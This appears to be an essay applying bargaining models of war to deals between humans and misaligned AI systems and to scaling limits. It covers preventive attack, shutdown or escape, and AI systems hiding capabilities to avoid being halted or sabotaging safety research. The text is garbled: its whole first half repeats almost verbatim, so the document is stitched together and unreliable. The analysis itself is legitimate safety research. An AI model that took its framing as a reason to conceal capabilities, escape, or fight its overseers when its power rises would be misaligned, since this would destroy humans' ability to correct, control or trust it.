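# Scaling limits and pauses as ways to manage shifts in power between humans and AI systems

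## How rising AI power undermines deals with AI systems

Scaling limits are rules that restrict how far or how fast developers make AI systems more capable. Some are company policies that require certain safeguards before a model passes a certain level of capability. Others cap the computation used to train or run a model, or impose a pause, which halts specified training, testing or deployment. Developers generally justify their own policies by the need for safeguards to keep up with capabilities. Political science research on why wars start suggests that such rules might also keep the balance of power between humans and AI systems steady enough for the two to make agreements that last.

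These deals would be with misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. *Making deals with early schemers*, a post on the blog of the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes one such deal. An AI company cannot tell whether its model is secretly working against it, so it offers to pay the model for honesty. The money goes to a foundation that furthers the model's interests, and most of it stays in escrow until people can check whether the model kept its side of the deal, perhaps years later and with much better tools. In return, the model shows how it is misaligned, stops sabotaging safety research, reports the security holes it knows about and keeps working.

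A deal is an arrangement in which an AI system cooperates or reveals its aims in return for something humans promise, and it lasts only while both sides prefer it to conflict. Redwood Research thinks the main obstacle is that the AI may doubt humans will pay. The group is more hopeful that the AI will keep its word, because the payment gives it a stake in a future that humans control. That incentive weakens as the AI gets stronger. Redwood Research is describing "early" systems, which have at most about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future. Such a system has good reason to protect the payment held for it in escrow. If the same system had an even chance of winning a conflict, it could demand much more than the escrow account holds.

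### Why some peaceful division beats fighting

Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that because fighting is risky and costly, under very broad conditions there are settlements that both sides would prefer to a fight. It is therefore puzzling that rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on one.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a compact version of the argument. Two sides dispute a stake of size 1. In Powell's case the stake is territory; for humans and AI systems it might be computing power, money or control over what happens next. If the sides fight, the winner takes everything, but the fighting destroys a share d of the stake. Let p be the probability that the AI side wins. Fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the AI side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans. These amounts add up to 1 − d, so peace leaves an extra d, called the bargaining surplus, for the two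 sides to divide. With d = 0.2 and p = 0.1, fighting is worth 0.08 to the AI side and 0.72 to humans, so both sides do better with any settlement that gives the AI side between 0.08 and 0.28.

Some stakes cannot be divided, such as whether a particular model keeps running. Powell argues that the two sides could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as a fight would, without the damage. Beforehand, both would prefer the lottery to fighting, but the loser may refuse to honour the result. The obstacle is therefore a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to conflict but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it.

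In this argument, "power" means the quantity p. Capability is what a system can do on tasks, as estimated by tests. It contributes to power, but a model could get much better at chemistry questions while its chances in a conflict with humans barely change. The argument requires no claim about what AI systems feel or want. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026), the newest formal treatment of bargaining between humans and AI, interprets a party's preferences as a summary of what its members reliably do.

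### What happens when p rises

A power shift is a change in p between two dates at which the sides could bargain or fight. Powell, following Fearon, repeats the game over infinitely many periods, each with a new stake of 1. After the first period, p rises by D and then stays constant. Both sides value each period at δ times the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1, so receiving 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) today. If the AI side is gaining power, humans are losing it and must choose in the first period between fighting and waiting.

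If they fight at once, they win with probability 1 − p and keep what survives for good. That is worth

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

If they wait, the most they can get in the first period is the whole stake. From the second period on, the AI side could win a fight with probability p + D, so it will accept nothing below (p + D)(1 − d) per period, whatever it agreed to earlier. Humans keep the rest. Waiting is therefore worth at most

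1 + δ[1 − (p + D)(1 − d)]/(1 − δ).

Humans fight when the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns the comparison into

(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − δ(p + D)(1 − d),

and dividing by 1 − d and solving for D gives

D > [d/(1 − d) + (1 − δ)p]/δ.

The right-hand side is the largest tolerable shift, meaning the largest shift in power at which the weakening side still prefers a deal to preventive action. Preventive action means attacking, shutting the other side down or escaping now because one's position is about to get worse. Here, both sides know p, d and D, and neither is confused or malicious. Both would gain if the AI side could bind itself to the first-period terms, but it can't, and humans know that in advance.

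As δ approaches 1, so that the future counts almost as much as the present, the condition simplifies to D > d/(1 − d). With d = 0.2, the largest tolerable shift is 0.25. If p is again 0.1, fighting now is worth 0.72 per period to humans. If p is about to rise to 0.3, humans will have to concede 0.24 and can keep 0.76, so they wait. If it is about to rise to 0.4, they will have to concede 0.32 and can keep only 0.68, so they fight. A lower δ makes humans tolerate somewhat larger shifts, because the AI side can give up the whole stake in the first period, which then counts for more relative to later periods.

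| Cost of conflict d | Largest tolerable shift as δ approaches 1 | Largest tolerable shift with δ = 0.9 and p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

In the last row, the conflict is so destructive that no power shift could make it worth starting, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1.

Powell also states the result more generally, saying that bargaining breaks down when the per-period shift in what one side could secure by fighting is larger than the bargaining surplus. An earlier article, *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004), finds the same mechanism in other scholars' models of coups, civil wars and the ways political parties entrench their policies. In one of these models, a government of the poor promises low taxes to prevent a coup by the rich during an economic crisis. Once the crisis passes,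 a coup is no longer a threat and the government has no reason to keep taxes low, so the rich stage the coup during the crisis. These models involve parties other than states, which is some reason to think the mechanism could also apply to AI systems. But this evidence comes from models, and none of them includes an AI system as a party.

In this theory, the side losing power attacks. Monteiro and Debs (2018) observe in *An Economic Theory of War* that a rising state in the Fearon and Powell models has an interest in keeping the peace while it grows. They also point to Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that went to war anyway. The models therefore give humans the motive to act first, but they do not imply that an AI system gaining power is safe. An AI system that expects its developer to replace it may also see itself as the side losing power.

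### Cheap shutdown leaves little surplus

For d = 0.01, the largest tolerable shift is about 0.01, so humans would prefer to act now if they expected the AI side's chance of winning to rise by much more than one percentage point.

Early AI systems may well sit near that end of the scale. A company that can switch a model off with a few commands loses the model's work and some time, but almost everything else at stake survives. Peace saves only what conflict would have destroyed, so there is very little to share as a reward for keeping a deal. Easy shutdown is usually considered a safety feature, and it does protect humans, but it also means they give up almost nothing by shutting a system down early. A system that can work this out has little reason to trust an offer that depends on humans choosing to wait.

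The size of d depends on what it includes. Redwood Research thinks an early misaligned system could do a lot to reduce the danger from its more capable successors, by exposing sabotage or explaining how such systems collude. Shutting it down would lose that help, and d should include the loss. If the help is valuable and hard to get elsewhere, d could be well above 0.01 even when the shutdown itself is trivial. Nobody has measured d, and when d is small the tolerable shift is close to proportional to it, so a tenfold error in d leads to a roughly tenfold error in the tolerable shift.

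### Goldstein's argument for limiting capability growth

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied the bargaining model to AI and concluded that war between humans and AI systems is a serious possibility. The three causes he stresses are power shifts, disagreement about who would win, and a lack of the shared conventions, such as borders or the protection of civilians, that help human enemies limit a war.

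He expects large shifts partly because of scaling laws, the regular relationship between a language model's accuracy and the data and computation used to train it. Developers have a financial motive to keep adding both, so he expects capability to keep rising. He adds that some abilities emerge suddenly, citing experiments in which models trained with more computation began to pass benchmarks that smaller ones had failed. AI systems also increasingly help to improve AI systems, so each gain could speed up the next.

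These three considerations do not bear equally on D. Scaling laws describe prediction error, and Goldstein infers from them that the probability of winning a conflict may change (he says only that greater capability "could" raise it). Benchmark jumps are likewise only jumps in test scores. Self-improvement seems the most worrying of the three under the formula, because it could raise p a long way before humans have another chance to renegotiate. Goldstein also draws on research on preventive war to explain why speed matters. When power shifts fast, leaders of a declining state treat the speed as a sign of how far behind they will end up, and they have less time to find allies or reach an accommodation.

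Goldstein also describes bargains that would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch weakens an AI system, and granting a system the right to improve itself even a little shifts some power to it. Redwood Research's deal also weakens the AI. A system that keeps its promise to report its security holes and the signals it uses to collude gives up part of its p long before most of the payment is due. It then depends on the good faith of people who have less reason to fear it. Promises between countries face a similar difficulty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes how other states may discount American promises made before the United States has powerful AI, because what it could gain later by breaking them may far exceed anything it gave up when it made them.

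To address power shifts, Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and ruling out recursive self-improvement by restricting the ability of AI systems to improve AI systems. He gives no figure for how much growth is too much, but Powell's condition implies that the limit should keep the rise in p between one chance to bargain and the next below the largest tolerable shift. The effect of many such rises in succession is a separate question.

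Treating scaling policies as a way to preserve deals with AI systems is an interpretation. Goldstein argues for slower growth on bargaining grounds, while developers defend their thresholds as a way to make sure that safeguards are ready. These aims can lead to different conclusions if, for example, a company has excellent safeguards for a model far more powerful than its last one. Training could go ahead by the developers' reasoning, but Goldstein's argument would still count against it, since the jump in power may be larger than any existing deal could survive.

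In Powell's model of preventive war, weakening states can stop a rival's rise only by fighting. Humans have another option because they still decide which AI systems get trained. In Mohseni's two-period model, humans can halt the transition to more capable, independent AI and keep the terms they already have. They halt whenever the later agreement would leave them with less. If some later division would have made both sides better off, the halt wastes a gain that a credible promise from the AI would have preserved. Goldstein recommends slower growth as a cure, whereas Mohseni's model treats halting as a harmful result of the commitment problem. I see no serious contradiction, since a halt can be much less harmful than a fight and still be a loss.

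## How rising AI power undermines deals with AI systems

Scaling limits are rules that restrict how far or how fast developers make AI systems more capable. Some are company policies that require certain safeguards before a model passes a certain level of capability. Others cap the computation used to train or run a model, or impose a pause, which halts specified training, testing or deployment. Developers generally justify their own policies by saying that safeguards need to keep up with capabilities. Political science research on why wars start suggests that scaling limits might also keep the balance of power between humans and AI systems steady enough for the two to make lasting agreements.

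These deals would be with misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. *Making deals with early schemers*, a blog post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes one. An AI company that cannot tell whether its model is secretly working against it offers to pay the model for honesty. The money goes to a foundation whose job is to further the model's interests, and most of it stays in escrow until people can check whether the model kept its side, perhaps years later and with much better tools. In return, the model shows how it is misaligned, stops sabotaging safety research, reports the security holes it knows about and keeps working.

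In a deal, an AI system cooperates or reveals its aims in return for something humans promise, and the deal lasts only while both sides prefer it to conflict. Redwood Research thinks the main obstacle is that the AI may doubt humans will pay. The group is more hopeful that the AI will keep its word, because the payment gives it a stake in a future that humans control. That incentive weakens as the AI gets stronger. The group is discussing "early" systems, which have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future and so have good reason to protect a payment held in escrow. A system with an even chance of winning a conflict could demand far more than the escrow account holds.

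### Why some peaceful division beats fighting

Fearon argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that because fighting is risky and costly, there are, under very broad conditions, settlements that both sides would prefer to a fight. The puzzle is why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on one.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) models two sides disputing a stake of size 1. In the paper the stake is territory; for humans and AI systems it might be computing power, money or control over what happens next. If the sides fight, a share d of the stake is destroyed and the winner takes the rest. If the AI side wins with probability p, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the AI side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans. These amounts add up to 1 − d, so peace leaves a bargaining surplus of d to divide beyond what each side could expect from fighting. With d = 0.2 and p = 0.1, fighting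 is worth 0.08 to the AI side and 0.72 to humans, so any settlement that gives the AI side between 0.08 and 0.28 is better for both than fighting.

Some stakes cannot be divided, such as whether a particular model keeps running. Powell argues that the two sides could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as a fight would, and so avoid the damage of fighting. Both would prefer the lottery to a fight before the draw, but the loser may refuse to honour the result. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to conflict but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it.

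In this argument, "power" means the quantity p. It differs from capability, which is what a system can do on tasks, as estimated by tests. Capability contributes to power, but a model could get much better at chemistry questions while its chances in a conflict with humans barely change. The argument also doesn't need any claim about what AI systems feel. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, a recent formal treatment of bargaining between humans and AI, Mohseni (2026) interprets a party's preferences simply as a summary of what its members reliably do.

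### What happens when p rises

A power shift is a change in p between two dates at which the sides could bargain or fight. Powell, following Fearon, repeats the game over infinitely many periods, each with a new stake of 1. After the first period, p rises by D and then stays constant. Both sides value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1, so receiving 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) today. If the AI side is the one gaining power, humans have to choose between fighting and waiting in the first period.

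If they fight at once, they win with probability 1 − p and keep what survives for good. That is worth

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

If they wait, the most they can get in the first period is the whole stake. From the second period on, the AI side could win a fight with probability p + D, so it will accept nothing below (p + D)(1 − d) per period, whatever it agreed to earlier. Humans keep the rest. Waiting is therefore worth at most

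1 + δ[1 − (p + D)(1 − d)]/(1 − δ).

Humans fight when the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns the comparison into

(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − δ(p + D)(1 − d),

and dividing by 1 − d and solving for D gives

D > [d/(1 − d) + (1 − δ)p]/δ.

The right-hand side is the largest tolerable shift, meaning the largest power shift at which the weakening side still prefers a deal to preventive action. Preventive action means attacking, shutting the other side down or escaping now because one's position is about to get worse. In this scenario, both sides know p, d and D, and neither is confused or malicious. Both would gain if the AI side could commit to generous later terms, but it can't, and humans know this in advance.

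As δ approaches 1, so that the future counts almost as much as the present, the condition simplifies to D > d/(1 − d). With d = 0.2, the largest tolerable shift is 0.25. With p = 0.1 again, fighting now is worth 0.72 per period to humans. If p is about to rise to 0.3, humans will have to concede 0.24 and keep 0.76, so they wait. If p is about to rise to 0.4, they will have to concede 0.32 and keep only 0.68, so they fight. A lower δ makes humans somewhat more tolerant of a shift, because the AI side can concede the whole stake in the first period, which then counts for more relative to later periods.

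| Cost of conflict d | Largest tolerable shift as δ approaches 1 | Largest tolerable shift with δ = 0.9 and p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

In the last row, conflict is so destructive that no power shift could make it worth starting, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1.

Powell also states more generally that bargaining breaks down when the per-period shift in what one side could secure by fighting is larger than the bargaining surplus. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) had already traced the same mechanism through other scholars' models of coups, civil wars and political parties entrenching their policies. In one of these models, a government of the poor promises low taxes to head off a coup by the rich. Once the economic crisis passes, a coup is no longer a threat and the government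 has no reason to keep taxes low, so the rich strike during the crisis. This range of conflicts between parties other than states is some reason to think the mechanism could carry over to AI systems, but the evidence comes from models, none of which has an AI system as a party.

In this theory, the weakening side attacks. Monteiro and Debs observe in *An Economic Theory of War* (2018) that a rising state in the models of Fearon and Powell has an interest in keeping the peace while it grows. They also point to Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that went to war anyway. So humans have the motive to move first in these models, but a growing AI system could still be dangerous. An AI system that expects its developer to replace it may also see itself as the weakening side.

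### Cheap shutdown leaves little surplus

When d = 0.01, the largest tolerable shift is about 0.01, so humans would prefer to act now if they expected the AI side's chance of winning to rise by much more than one percentage point.

Conflict between humans and early AI systems may well destroy very little. A company that can switch a model off with a few commands loses the model's work and some time, but almost everything else at stake survives. Peace saves only what conflict would have destroyed, so there is very little to share as a reward for keeping a deal. Easy shutdown protects humans, but it also means they give up almost nothing by shutting a system down early. A system that can work this out has little reason to trust an offer that depends on their patience.

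How small d is depends on which losses it includes. Redwood Research thinks an early misaligned system could do a lot to reduce the danger from its more capable successors, by exposing its own sabotage or explaining how it would collude with other copies. Shutting the system down would lose that help, so d should include the loss. If the help is valuable and hard to get elsewhere, d could be well above 0.01 even when the shutdown itself is trivial. Estimates of d for AI systems are currently guesswork. When d is small, the tolerable shift is nearly proportional to it, so a tenfold error in d leads to a roughly tenfold error in the tolerable shift.

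### Goldstein's argument for limiting capability growth

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied the bargaining model to AI and concluded that there is a significant chance of war between humans and AI systems. Power shifts are one of three causes he stresses. The others are disagreement about who would win and a lack of shared conventions, such as borders or the protection of civilians, that help human enemies limit a war.

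He expects large shifts partly because of scaling laws, the regular relationship between a language model's accuracy and the data and computation used to train it. Developers have a financial motive to keep adding both, so he expects capability to keep rising. He adds that some abilities emerge suddenly, citing experiments in which models trained with more computation abruptly began to pass benchmarks that smaller models had failed. AI systems also increasingly help to improve AI systems, so each gain could speed up the next.

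These three considerations bear on D unequally. Scaling laws describe prediction error, and it takes an inference to get from that to the probability of winning a conflict (p). Goldstein writes only that greater capability "could" raise p. Benchmark jumps require the same inference because they are jumps in test scores. Self-improvement seems the most worrying of the three in terms of the formula, because it could raise p a long way before humans have another chance to renegotiate. Goldstein takes another reason that speed matters from research on preventive war. Leaders of a declining state treat a fast shift as a sign of how far behind they will end up, and they have less time to find allies or reach an accommodation.

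He also describes bargains that would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI system, and granting a system the right to improve itself even a little would shift some power to it. The deal that Redwood Research proposes would also weaken the AI. A system that keeps its promise to report its security holes and the signals it uses to collude gives up part of its p long before most of the payment is due. It then depends on the good faith of people who have less reason to fear it. Promises between countries face a similar problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes how other states may discount promises the United States makes before it has powerful AI, because it may later gain far more by breaking them than it gave up in making them.

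To address power shifts, Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and ruling out recursive self-improvement by restricting AI systems' ability to improve AI systems. He gives no figure for how much growth is too much, but under Powell's condition, the limit should keep the rise in p between one chance to bargain and the next below the largest tolerable shift. The cumulative effect of many such rises is a separate question.

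Reading scaling policies as a way to protect deals with AI systems is an interpretation. Goldstein argues for slower growth on bargaining grounds, while developers defend their thresholds as a way to make sure that safeguards are ready. These aims can lead to different decisions. If a company has excellent safeguards in place for a model far more powerful than its last one, the developers' reasoning allows training to go ahead. But the jump in power would still be a problem for bargaining, because it may be larger than any existing deal could survive.

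In Powell's model of preventive war, a weakening state can stop a rival's rise only by fighting. Humans have another option because they still decide which AI systems to train. In Mohseni's two-period model, humans can halt the transition to more capable, independent AI and keep their current terms, and they do so whenever the later agreement would leave them with less. If some later division would have made both sides better off, the halt wastes that gain, and a credible promise from the AI would have prevented the waste. Goldstein recommends slower growth as a cure for the commitment problem, while in Mohseni's model a halt is one of the losses the problem causes. The two views are compatible because a halt can be much less harmful than a fight and still leave both sides worse off than a credible agreement would.

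Goldstein confines his argument to AI systems of roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems pose little risk whatever their goals. Strategic models stop being useful for much stronger ones, just as they don't help explain why people step on anthills, because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. If he is right, d is small both when humans can shut the AI down with little loss and later when the AI could push humans aside with little loss, so deals have the most room somewhere in between.

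Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, similarly restrict themselves to "moderately powerful" systems, but they are more pessimistic about the starting point. They argue that under today's law, humans and AI systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. They propose giving AI systems basic private-law rights so that the two sides can trade. If they are right about the dilemma, holding D down would not be enough, because each side would have a reason to attack even if p stayed constant.

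Humans could also end up worse off even if a deal prevents a fight. Mohseni points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed, and for humans that may be less than they had before AI. In the worked example, when p rises peacefully from 0.1 to 0.3, the share humans can keep after giving the AI side enough to prevent a fight falls from 0.92 to 0.76.

### Two unified sides that know each other's strength

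The derivation treats each side as a single party with one set of aims. Goldstein thinks the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the players, so he means his analysis to cover one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical copies or a union of different systems. That may be fair for wars, but it seems too quick for deals, because whoever makes a promise must also keep it. Redwood Research notes that a model will by default forget a negotiation once it is over, and suggests training the model on documents about the deal so that it acts on the terms elsewhere. The group is optimistic about this but says it is unclear how to do it. Some models may also scheme in one context and behave quite differently in another, which would make it hard to say who agreed to what.

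A deal with most of today's AI systems could also lapse without any of them breaking it, because the mix of systems can change. Mohseni assumes that AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Under that assumption, variants that leave a share to humans lose ground to variants that leave nothing, unless the expected penalty for leaving nothing is at least as large as that share.

Humans are not a single party either. Powell analyses a case in which a ruling faction takes its country to war because fighting improves the faction's chances of staying in power, even though the country as a whole would do better with a settlement. A company that would lose its lead by honouring a deal with an AI system could be in a similar position.

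The assumption that both sides know p is probably the weaker one. Benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right, and as Goldstein observes, there is no obvious way to convert that into a chance of victory. There are no earlier conflicts to learn from, and he suspects that many people would put the human chance of winning at 1. Disagreement about p can prevent a deal by itself. Suppose d is 0.2, the AI side puts its own chance at 0.5, and humans put the AI side's chance at 0.2. The AI side will accept no less than 0.4 of the stake and humans no less than 0.64, which together exceed the whole. Any disagreement larger than d/(1 − d) rules out a settlement, and this threshold is the same as the largest tolerable shift for patient parties. When shutdown would destroy very little of the stake, a disagreement of just over one percentage point is enough to prevent a deal, and no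 limit on growth would remove that disagreement.

A limit could even make the disagreement worse. Mohseni shows that all highly capable AI systems, including aligned ones, hide what they can do if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, concealment is easy enough, and such systems are not too common. Better measurement would help, but it would not always favour peace. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 as it grew more certain that Hitler was an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. Accurate tests of an AI system could similarly lead to conflict if they showed that its power was about to rise by more than humans could tolerate.

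## Limiting the size, the pace or the total of a power shift

A scaling limit can hold back AI capability in three ways. It can restrict the size of each step, which is the increase in capability between two points at which a developer has committed to test and, if necessary, stop. It can set a minimum time between steps. Or it can cap total capability, however slowly developers approach the cap. All three affect p, the AI side's chance of winning a conflict, but a deal that survives under one kind of limit may fail under another. How capability converts into power is a separate and hard question, so we assume for now that both sides know how much each step adds to p.

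Powell's condition concerns the shift in power from one period to the next. Even if a developer keeps each period's shift well below the largest tolerable one, a deal could still fail, because humans can add up the shifts they expect and act on the total.

### Small shifts that add up

In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, Krainin (2017) models power shifts over any number of periods. He shows that a deal depends on the highest discounted value that fighting will ever have for the rising side, not only on its value in the next period. War therefore follows under more conditions than earlier models had shown, and a slow but persistent shift can cause it.

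The argument carries over to the notation used so far. Suppose p rises by a total of S over the next k periods. Peace yields 1 per period, or 1/(1 − δ) in all. Once the rise is complete, the AI side could secure (p + S)(1 − d) per period by fighting, so a peaceful path has to leave it at least that much from then on. Seen from today, that claim is worth δ^k(p + S)(1 − d)/(1 − δ), and humans can have at most the rest. No deal can last if humans would get more than this by fighting now, which happens when

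(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − δ^k(p + S)(1 − d).

Dividing by 1 − d and rearranging gives

δ^k S > d/(1 − d) + (1 − δ^k)p.

With k = 1, this is the one-step condition. For larger k, the left-hand side contains the whole cumulative shift, discounted for the time it takes to arrive.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the arithmetic is not Krainin's. Let p = 0.1, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.95 a year, and let p rise from 0.1 to 0.6 in five yearly steps of 0.1. The first step easily meets the condition, with 0.095 on the left-hand side and 0.255 on the right. The other four also meet it, because the right-hand side grows with p. But taken together, the five steps give 0.387 on the left and 0.273 on the right, so the deal fails.

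| Expected rise in p | Discounted shift | Largest the deal can survive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in one year, then no more | 0.095 | 0.255 | passes |
| 0.5 in one year | 0.475 | 0.255 | fails |
| 0.5 in five yearly rises of 0.1 | 0.387 | 0.273 | fails |
| 0.5 spread evenly over 10 years | 0.299 | 0.290 | fails |
| 0.5 spread evenly over 11 years | 0.284 | 0.293 | passes |
| 0.25 in one year, then no more | 0.238 | 0.255 | passes |

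In the five-year case, fighting at once is worth 14.4 to humans, measured in years of holding the whole stake. The best peaceful path is worth at most 12.6. Waiting a year before fighting is worth at most 13.2, even if the AI side gives humans everything during that year. Humans therefore attack at the outset, although no single rise would have given them a reason to.

Making the steps smaller doesn't lower the total. If the same rise came in sixty monthly steps of about 0.008 each, the five-year total would still be 0.387 against 0.273. A limit on step size rules out a sudden jump like the one in the second row of the table, and it gives people more chances to measure a system and stop. But it cannot keep the total within bounds without some control over how often the steps come or where they end.

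Krainin also finds that a power shift may cause war only after a delay. Suppose p stays at 0.1 for twenty years and then goes through the five annual rises. Today the shift passes the test, at 0.139 against 0.322, because the rises are so far away. In year 20 it fails exactly as before. Both sides gain from peace until then, so the deal holds for twenty years and breaks just before the first rise. A deal meant to last must pass the test on the day the two sides make it and at every later date.

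Krainin presents the result as a link between bargaining models and Power Transition Theory, a school of international relations that emphasises long-term shifts in power. The long-term view seems natural for AI, since few people on either side of a deal would expect capability growth to end with the next model. The weakening side's actions then depend on its forecast of the entire power shift, which is much harder to agree on than the effect of one step.

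### How much slowing down helps

Spreading the shift over eleven years works only because of discounting. Humans enjoy good terms during the years before the shift is complete, and those years count for more than the later ones. If the last year of an even rise is the hardest to pass, as it is in the examples with d = 0.2, the shortest schedule that keeps the deal alive is the smallest whole number of years k that satisfies

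k ≥ ln[(p + S)/(p + d/(1 − d))] / ln(1/δ).

For a total rise of 0.5, this gives very different answers depending on how patient the parties are.

| Yearly discount factor δ | Shortest even schedule for a rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 years |
| 0.95 | 11 years |
| 0.99 | 54 years |
| 0.999 | 539 years |

Slowing down therefore does little against a very patient party, and as δ approaches 1 no schedule is slow enough. The model gives both sides the same δ, and the right value for a company, a government or humanity as a whole is debatable. A government that cares about future generations may be very patient. A company worried about its next funding round probably isn't, and it might accept a slow loss of power that the government would resist.

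The eleven-year schedule also requires terms that heavily favor humans at first. Peace is worth at most 14.5 to humans and fighting is worth 14.4, so they stay at peace only if the AI side lets them have almost the entire stake for eleven years. The AI side could accept this because its strength will secure it at least 0.48 of the stake every year afterwards. Redwood Research's proposal is somewhat similar in that it also pays the AI mostly later, but it requires the AI to trust humans to release the escrow, whereas under this schedule the AI side's own future power guarantees its share. If the AI side insisted on a substantial share from the beginning, the growth would have to be even slower.

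All of this is much harder when little is lost in a shutdown. If d is 0.01 instead of 0.2, with δ back at 0.95, an even rise of 0.5 has to take 61 years. Krainin's condition is then hardest to meet in the seventh year, when p has reached only about 0.16. The end of the rise is too distant to matter much, but the first few percentage points already exceed what such a small surplus can cover. This is why the condition uses the highest discounted value along the path, which need not come at the end.

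### What a ceiling adds

A ceiling on the total shift can work even without discounting. If the total shift is no larger than d/(1 − d), the left-hand side of the condition never exceeds the right, whatever k and δ are. With d = 0.2, the limit is 0.25, so p could rise from 0.1 to 0.35 overnight or over a century without undoing a deal. For patient parties, a ceiling is the only one of the three controls that can keep a large cumulative shift from undoing a deal.

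This depends on both sides expecting the ceiling to stay where it is. Suppose p rises to 0.35 next year and both sides expect a new limit to let it reach 0.6 five years later. The relevant total is then 0.5 over six years, and the deal fails today. The eleven-year schedule has a similar weakness. It passes because p stops at 0.6. If p kept rising at the same pace, the thirteenth year would fail the test (0.303 against 0.299), so the parties also need to know where growth ends.

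Passing the test removes one obstacle to a deal, and others remain even if p never changes. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, distinguish preventive war from preemptive war, which one side starts because it fears an immediate attack. Preemption requires an advantage to striking first. Powell shows that such an advantage works like a hidden power shift. Suppose the AI side wins with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if humans do. By choosing to talk, either side hands the other the chance to strike first. No division satisfies both sides when

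2f > d/(1 − d),

which is the same threshold as before. With d = 0.2, a gap of more than 0.25 between striking first and being struck rules out a settlement. An AI system that could defeat its developer by surprise, but that its developer could easily delete if forewarned, might well create a gap of that size. A freeze on capability would leave it untouched.

Keeping the balance steady may also be expensive. Powell describes a state that can deter its rival only by spending heavily on arms in every period, and that may prefer to fight in the hope of ending the expense. His example is Eisenhower, who worried in 1953 that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Humans who had to monitor and contain a capable AI system indefinitely would be similarly tempted to get rid of it, even with p fixed at a low level.

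### When the deal itself shifts power

So far, p has risen regardless of what the two sides agreed. In some bargains, the concession itself changes the balance, as when a developer grants an AI system more computing power or fewer restrictions. Refusing every concession might then seem best for humans, since each one strengthens the side that will make the next demand.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, shows that this is mostly wrong. In the model, one state proposes a division of territory in each period, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period, so a state that accepts a loss gets a period of peace but is weaker afterwards. Fearon proves that the game has a unique equilibrium, in which no war occurs, provided that the territory is divisible, neither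 state likes risk for its own sake, and the chance of winning changes continuously with territory. In each period, the proposing state asks for the most that the other will accept.

In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. The weakening side then gives up c(1 − δ)² per period, where c is its loss from a war. If δ = 0.95 and a war is as damaging as losing the whole stake for four years (roughly what d = 0.2 implies), it gives up 0.01 a year. If territory had no effect on power, it would concede 0.2 immediately, so the prospect of future demands makes it concede much less at a time but doesn't make it fight.

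At that rate a shift of 0.5 takes about fifty years, compared with eleven in the earlier example. The difference comes from what the rising side can offer in return. When power grows independently of the deal, the AI side can compensate humans by letting them keep nearly everything for a while. In Fearon's model, power consists of the resources themselves, so the rising side cannot give them back during the transition without giving up its gains.

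However, the slow shift in Fearon's model has no natural limit in this case, and the weakening side eventually loses everything without a fight. In another case, a small gain in territory greatly changes the odds of winning a war, and the side that starts out well ahead gradually takes nearly all the territory. When territory changes the odds only a little, the two sides move toward a roughly equal division, which would be a large but peaceful loss for humans who start with most of the resources. These last two results assume that both sides are equally good at turning resources into power, and there is little reason to expect that of humans and AI systems.

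Gradual concessions can also succeed where a single transfer fails. Baliga and Sjöström give an example in which each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the poorer side wins with probability 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share of the stake. If the poorer side starts with a share of 0.1, it would need about 0.67 to prefer peace, because any transfer also makes it stronger. The richer side would rather fight than let it have more than 0.64. Transferring the resources in instalments can solve the problem if the recipient commits to staying peaceful until the next instalment arrives. That commitment is unnecessary if new resources take a full period to add to fighting strength, since the next instalment then arrives before the recipient can use the last one. The time between steps can therefore matter for reasons unrelated to discounting. Unfortunately, an AI system that receives more computing power may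 be able to use it within hours.

### Jumps in power

Fearon's peaceful result can fail if a small gain in territory causes a large shift in power. In the paper's example, a river separates two states. Both can defend themselves as long as each controls its own bank, but a state that gains a foothold on the far side can conquer the other. The rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit that foothold. If it is dissatisfied with the existing division of territory and the other state cares enough about the future, they fight at the river.

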